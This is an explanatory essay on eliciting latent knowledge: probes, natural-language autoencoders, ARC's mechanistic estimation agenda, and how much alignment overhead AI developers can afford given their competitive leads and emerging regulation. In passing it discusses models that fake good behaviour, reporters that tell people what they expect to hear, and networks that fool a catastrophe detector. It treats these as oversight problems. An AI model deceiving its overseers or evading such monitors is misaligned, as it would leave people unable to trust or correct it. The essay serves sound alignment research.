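If people are too slow to explain what AI systems know, the systems could produce the explanations themselves. They have begun to do this in mathematics, where DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, writes proofs that a mathematician can check line by line.

A proof can take far less work to check than to find, which is encouraging for IDA and debate. But mathematics is unusually favourable because a discovery doesn't count as finished until it has a proof, so the AI must produce something that others can check. Training rewards the SmartVault's predictor only for forecasting the picture correctly, so it doesn't have to produce an argument.

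People can also confirm that each line of a proof follows from the earlier ones without seeing why the result is true. Understanding why may take much longer, so human attention can be the scarce resource even when AI supplies complete arguments.

Formal proof doesn't avoid the original problem, though it might guarantee that the diamond is safe without requiring the vault's owner to understand the argument. Software can check some proofs automatically, but only for claims in a formal language, starting from stated assumptions. The owner would therefore need a formal definition of "the diamond is in the room" in terms of the predictor's own variables, and finding one is the task of the direct translator.

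### Reading the answer from the network

A developer could read the answer from the predictor's internal activity without improving people's understanding. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small model that uses a network's activity to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Training a probe usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training the network does, so computation would not be an obstacle.

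In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could often recover the right answer anyway. The best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set.

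This test is encouraging because the models still represented the truth while giving false answers, as the SmartVault's predictor must when it forecasts a faked picture. But the researchers knew the true answers and could use them to train the probes.

In ELK, a probe is a small reporter and can fail in the same way as a large one. If the network's activity also represents what a well-informed person would believe, the probe may learn to detect that instead of the truth.

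One advantage of a small probe is that it can't do much reasoning of its own, so it mostly detects what the network has already computed. A predictor that only forecasts camera images may not need to compute what people would believe, which would make it hard to build a probe that simulates a person. A language model is riskier because predicting human writing requires tracking people's beliefs.

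In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues showed that a probe could find truth in a network's activity without labels. The probe compares the network's activity on a statement with its activity on the opposite statement, and has to give the two opposite answers. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* mentions Burns's argument that such methods should also work on superhuman systems, at least in typical cases. But a consistent person's beliefs also give opposite answers to opposite statements, so this test can't distinguish truth from what a person would believe.

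Another approach that needs few extra resources is to tell the model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge whether a user had added two digits correctly. The evaluator sometimes rewarded the model for accepting wrong sums, and each prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. They then told the model that its evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, which had never been true in training. On average, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. The method worked in six of nine runs and made little difference in the other three.

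A developer could use the same idea to ask the SmartVault's reporter for the answer that an all-knowing evaluator would reward. The reporter might give the true answer, or it might give the answer of the best-informed person it had learned to simulate, because no training case would distinguish the two.

### Translating activity into text

Anthropic has developed what it calls natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Such a translation might reveal a problem nobody had suspected, whereas a probe tests only for what its developer thought to check.

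An autoencoder normally has one part that compresses its input and another that tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. When the input is a network's activity and the compressed version is text, training can reward the text for how much it conveys about that activity, rather than for whether a person believes it. This removes the most direct incentive to tell people what they expect to hear.

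But text that helps rebuild the activity doesn't necessarily inform people. The two parts could come to give ordinary words private meanings, which is another form of ontology mismatch. The text could also leave something out. Suppose the predictor's activity represents 50 facts about the vault, and the text has room for ten. A description of the lighting, the walls and the camera's picture might rebuild most of the activity without mentioning that the diamond was gone.

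Anthropic reports that it increasingly applies its methods to real models, and that describing a model's inner workings in plain language makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. But these descriptions can still leave out the fact that matters in a particular case.

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described his team's move to a more pragmatic approach, in which it tests its methods on measurable tasks related to safety problems in current models. The change could be a sign that full explanations of trained networks are hard to reach, but it doesn't show that they are impossible or what resources one would require.

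Probes and translations could still make debate more effective. In a debate about the vault, Bob could cite a probe's reading as evidence that the predictor represents a theft. The judge would have to decide how much to trust the reading, but wouldn't have to understand the entire network.

### Explanations that only a computer can use

ARC has kept the goal of full explanations but no longer expects people to understand them. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations that are written in a formal language and might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use them to calculate how the network is likely to behave.

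The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is sampling, which means running it on many random inputs and counting. This works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. It would then take about 10¹⁸ runs to see the disaster once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

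ARC believes that something similar is possible for every network. It calls this the matching sampling principle. If a developer estimates a network's average output from N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, an algorithm with a suitable explanation of the network can satisfy

average squared error ≤ average variance of the output / N

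in about the time that N runs would take. The averages are over randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could simply state the answer to one question. The explanation can be at most a fixed multiple of the network's size.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition but gives an example. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, sampling suggests that it always does. A mechanistic algorithm can't extend this result to other inputs without an explanation that covers them.

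An explanation is useful only if the developer has enough compute to find it. ARC therefore proposes a second version of the principle, in which a program tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as the network learns. This program can take at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC notes that if the two take equally long, the alignment tax is 100%, and calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

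This is a looser standard than the small, ideally sublinear overhead that ARC demanded of IDA and debate in 2021. The principle also does not specify the constant, so the overhead could be much higher than 100%.

### How far ARC has got

ARC's main success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, whose weights are random. The algorithm starts with a statistical description of all the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, rather than running the network on particular inputs. The description includes averages and how different units vary together.

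For a fixed number of layers, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, the number of units in each layer. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that it did even better on rare outputs, sometimes coming within 30% of the right probability for events a hundred times too rare for sampling to measure. However, the algorithm scales worse than sampling as layers are added, and its code often takes longer to run because ARC hasn't optimised it for the hardware.

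The method doesn't yet work on trained networks. It tracks the simplest statistical patterns, which are the most important ones when the weights are random, but training can make much more complicated patterns important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training adjusts the network, which ARC expects to be much harder. By the end of 2025, ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. It has since opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

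David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, left very sceptical of its plans and set out his doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One doubt is that some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. A language model learns that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" only because it does in the training data. A program that finds explanations must accept facts like this without explanation, but must not accept "this model always behaves well" in the same way.

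In a 2026 reply, ARC gives a clearer answer than it had when Matolcsi wrote. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. It would accept unexplained facts only about outside data, and would prefer the simplest ones. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC hopes to find a single explanation of a trillion-parameter network that is about the same size as the network. *ARC's research agenda*, a later critique, objects that ARC avoids the difficulty by studying small networks on formal tasks, and that the difficulty will return when models learn from real data.

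Even a perfect explanation of this kind wouldn't solve ELK by itself. In ARC's plan, a separate detector classifies the network's outputs as catastrophic or not, and the algorithm estimates how often catastrophic ones occur. The developer then trains the network to minimize that estimate. ARC acknowledges that a network smarter than the detector could fool it. If the detector reports an intact diamond whenever the camera shows one, the algorithm might correctly estimate that the detector will almost never report a theft, even though thefts remain common.

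ARC's other idea is to use explanations to notice when something happens for an unusual reason. In the training cases, the camera shows a diamond because a diamond is in front of it. If the predictor forecasts the same picture for a different reason, the developer could reject the plan without training an honest reporter. According to the same critique, new situations can also be harmless. A new lamp in the vault would change how the picture comes about, and ARC has no concrete method for telling this apart from tampering.

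In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern. This contradicts the premise of the 2021 objection, except that a computer rather than a person would now use the explanation. Christiano is somewhat encouraged by the history of mathematics, in which people have usually managed to explain the patterns they found, but he gives the second bet less than a 50% chance of being right. If ARC's approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within six to twelve months.

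## Whether AI developers can afford the extra cost

ARC would like the overhead to shrink towards zero, but a developer ahead of its rivals can accept more. It can use up some of its lead on oversight and still release a model as capable as theirs. How much overhead it can accept depends on how far ahead it is and how fast the industry's use of computation is growing.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose every developer's training computation grows by a factor of g each year, and one developer is m months ahead. It can already use as much computation as its rivals will have in m months, which is g^(m/12) times what they have now. If a safety method multiplies the cost of training by no more than this, the developer can adopt it and still match its rivals. The largest overhead it can afford, as a fraction of the unaligned benchmark, is therefore

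a = g^(m/12) − 1.

If g is 4, a six-month lead pays for an overhead of 100%, and a three-month lead for about 41%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computation used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

Epoch AI also combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, Epoch AI scored it 0.8 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a lead of about 20 days of progress at that rate.

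Longer leads have been rare. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The gaps are wider below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

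| Lead | Length | Affordable overhead, g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 Pro | About 20 days | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| o1 over the next model to pass it | 3 months | 41% | 50% | 57% |
| Closed models over open-weight models | 4 months | 59% | 71% | 82% |
| US models over Chinese models | 7 months | 124% | 156% | 184% |
| GPT-4 over the next model to pass it | 12 months | 300% | 400% | 500% |

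These lengths are rough, because the 0.8-point gap between the two leaders in June is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. They also depend on whether catching up means nearly matching a score or passing it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and Anthropic came within 0.1 points of its score after eight weeks but took four months to pass it. At g = 5, the shorter lead covers an overhead of 28% and the longer one covers about 75%.

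The formula also works in reverse, giving the amount of lead a method would use up. At g = 5, a method that doubles the computation uses up 5.2 months. IDA roughly doubled the computation in the 2018 experiments on small problems, and explaining all 1,000 physical effects in the earlier example would slightly more than double it. An American developer could lose that much time and stay ahead of the average Chinese competitor, but it would fall behind its closest American rival.

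Debate training could need eight times as many steps as the stage it replaces, according to the rough estimate given earlier. If that stage normally takes 10% of all training computation, the total rises by 70%, which would set a developer back four months. But debating every answer with Li and colleagues' protocol would set a developer back six years, based on the example in which the protocol multiplied the computation by about 19,000.

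### What the formula leaves out

Epoch AI's growth figure measures only the amount of computation, but better algorithms also let developers get more from each unit. If better algorithms doubled the value of each unit every year, g would be 10, and a three-month lead would make up for an overhead of 78% instead of 50%.

Growth may also slow. Developers have been training each model for longer, by about 1.4 times a year, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Epoch AI expects the trend to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, g would fall to about 3.6. Epoch AI also points out that the leading developers may later be using so much of the world's supply of AI chips that their computing power can't grow much faster than that supply. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5 times a year. At that rate,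 a three-month lead offsets an overhead of only 26%, though rivals would also need longer to close a given gap in computation.

Developers' spending on computation also grows at different rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates that Anthropic's is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. If two developers start with equal spending and grow at those rates, after a year the faster one can take on an overhead of a third without falling behind. However, these figures include serving customers as well as training.

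Human time is a harder limit. In the earlier IDA example, people had to make six million judgements, which would take about 500 people a year. If the number of training questions grew as fast as computation, the developer would need 2,500 people the following year and 12,500 the year after.

Developers can't shorten every delay by spending more money. In IDA, each model has to finish training before it can help oversee the next. If a round takes a month, six rounds take six months even if the computation is free. Running many copies at once doesn't always help, because some calculations have to happen in sequence.

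Delay may also be setting developers back more than it used to. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. A developer that holds back a model to check it more thoroughly may therefore also lose that model's help in building the next one.

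Finally, the formula assumes that the overhead stays constant as models become more capable. Suppose instead that a method adds 10% to the benchmark's cost today, and that this extra cost grows as the benchmark's cost to the power 1.5, as in the earlier example. At g = 5, the overhead uses up a three-month lead after two years, when it reaches 50%, and a seven-month lead in less than three and a half years. This supports ARC's emphasis on how the overhead grows, even for readers who find its standard for the present overhead too strict.

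### Does a large overhead lose the race?

Some people think any sizeable alignment tax is fatal, because a developer that cares only about capability will get more of it than one that must also meet a safety requirement. The 9% in the table's top row gives this view some support, as does Anthropic's own position. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Chan and Huamani note that METR was reviewing the company's acceleration at the time.

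But developers have survived some delay. OpenAI's leaders wrote in an essay that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). In mid-November, OpenAI still had one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index. First place has changed often, so a developer that falls behind once may be able to catch up. Falling behind would matter much more if AI sped up its own development so much that no one could ever catch the leader.

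Others have long expected IDA to need government help. In an early online discussion of IDA, one participant estimated how much longer OpenAI would take to build an aligned, generally capable agent with it than to build an unaligned one as fast as possible on the same budget.

| IDA takes at most | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times as long | 3% |
| 2 times as long | 5% |
| 10 times as long | 30% |
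| 100 times as long | 60% |

That leaves a 40% chance that it takes more than a hundred times as long. These are one participant's guesses about a narrow version of IDA, in which distillation uses only imitation and whatever makes imitation safe. The participant reasoned that the best system from an unrestricted search will probably be much better than the best one from a search limited to models people can trust. They considered IDA perhaps the most promising approach available, but thought governments might have to restrict who can buy millions of hours of computing, which anyone with $10 million could otherwise do. Christiano was more optimistic. In 2017 he had given a perhaps 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually train safe agents as good as the best from a standard kind of reinforcement learning.

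If drastic regulation is necessary, governments need to know early. Christiano argued that this was a reason to start on alignment, since research would show how hard the problem was. Another participant doubted that the evidence would be clear enough. Little progress on a method could mean that competitive alignment is impossible, that the method is wrong, or that the researchers started too soon, so optimists could keep expecting a cheap solution until it was too late to prepare for an expensive one.

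A more hopeful view is that oversight pays for itself, because customers don't want unreliable systems. For example, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT, trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Giving the largest model this extra training took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3. The criticism that made DeepSeek's model better at mathematics also supports this view.

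However, customers pay only for the reliability they can notice. They will complain about a program that crashes, but not about a human simulator, because its answers match what they would have concluded anyway. So a developer has no commercial reason to replace it with a direct translator until the difference causes visible harm. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to fund much of the oversight that people can already do, but little of what ELK adds.

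A fourth group expects developers to avoid most of the cost. Developers would train models mainly on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming problems with automatic tests, and add a small amount of AI-assisted human oversight at the end. A supporter of this approach suggested that the resulting models could build their successors in the same way until the models found a better method. People would need a model that isn't faking its good behaviour, looks safe and competent, and is likely to stay that way as it improves its own views, but they wouldn't themselves need to perfect IDA or debate.

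This would require little extra computation by the formula's standard. If the final stage takes 2% of training computation, even a tenfold increase in that stage adds only 18% to the total, equivalent to about five weeks' lead. A critic objected that the approach leaves the central problem unsolved, since success on tasks with known answers doesn't show that a model is honest about questions nobody can check, such as whether it is faking its good behaviour.

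### What developers spend now

Few figures are public. Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13–20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of its research and development computation and AI-driven research took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If all of the 6% counted as overhead on the other 94%, it would use up about two weeks of lead at g = 5. The estimate covers only one week. The share that goes to anything like debate must be smaller than 6%, because safety work includes much besides overseeing models.

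Anthropic published the estimate as part of a proposal that developers report how much of their research AI carries out, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate on slowing down. This suggests that competition affects what Anthropic spends now, though it doesn't show by how much.

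In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align AI much smarter than people, and pledged to give this work 20% of the computation it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computation, and *Fortune* reported that month that it had never received the promised share.

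The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power has tripled every year since then, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for its spending, that amount would be less than 1% of what it had in 2026. A pledge of a fixed amount becomes less relevant to ELK over time, because ELK gets harder as the predictor gets larger.

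As far as is publicly known, no leading developer has trained a released general-purpose model by debate or IDA in the full form described earlier. Google DeepMind's debate training was a research experiment. DeepSeekMath-V2 is the closest released example, but its critics don't compete for a verdict. Developers disclose little about their training, so they may be using parts of either method. Computation alone can't explain the lack of adoption, because the experiments also showed that critics exploited weak judges and that good judges were scarce.

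### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models, and all three let developers choose their oversight methods. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

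A developer that promised in its published plan to use debate would have to follow the plan or change it openly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its plan. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes, so the publicity from a fine would matter more than the money.

### Limits for every developer

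If every developer had to meet the same safety requirement, none would fall behind the others by paying to meet it. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a voluntary version. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of safeguards before each increase.

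The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and people become more capable. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman argue a system vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. ARC has a similar concern about knowledge that people can't follow, but it wants to build such systems and get truthful answers from them, while OpenAI's leaders would hold the systems back until people can keep up.

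Pachocki suggests measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model, before the later stages of training, predicts the next fragment of text. Developers usually report its logarithm, the loss. The Rupture Brief reports that the loss on OpenAI's private test of computer code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

A limit of this kind would change the value of a lead. Suppose all developers agree to stop at 0.76 until they pass a test of monitoring, and one gets there three months early. Without the agreement, it would lose its lead by spending those three months on debate training. With the agreement, it can't go further until its monitoring is good enough to pass, so developers would compete on oversight too. Below the limit, the old incentives would still apply.

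Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they are 14 points apart on Epoch AI's index, which is about a year's progress.

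A developer that reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Because this training rewards results and not explanations, it could also widen the gap between what a model knows and what people understand.

Developers would also have to trust one another's measurements. Each tests its models on its own private code, so their scores aren't comparable, and OpenAI's essays don't mention an outside body that would check the scores. Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Amodei has proposed that the law require this, along with audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would set thresholds for risky automated AI research. A company that crossed one would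 have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how competition can get in the way of independent checks. The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

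Even evaluators with full access would need a test that a human simulator can't pass. An agreement could give developers the time and money to use debate or IDA properly, but they would still have to decide when human understanding matched the AI's.
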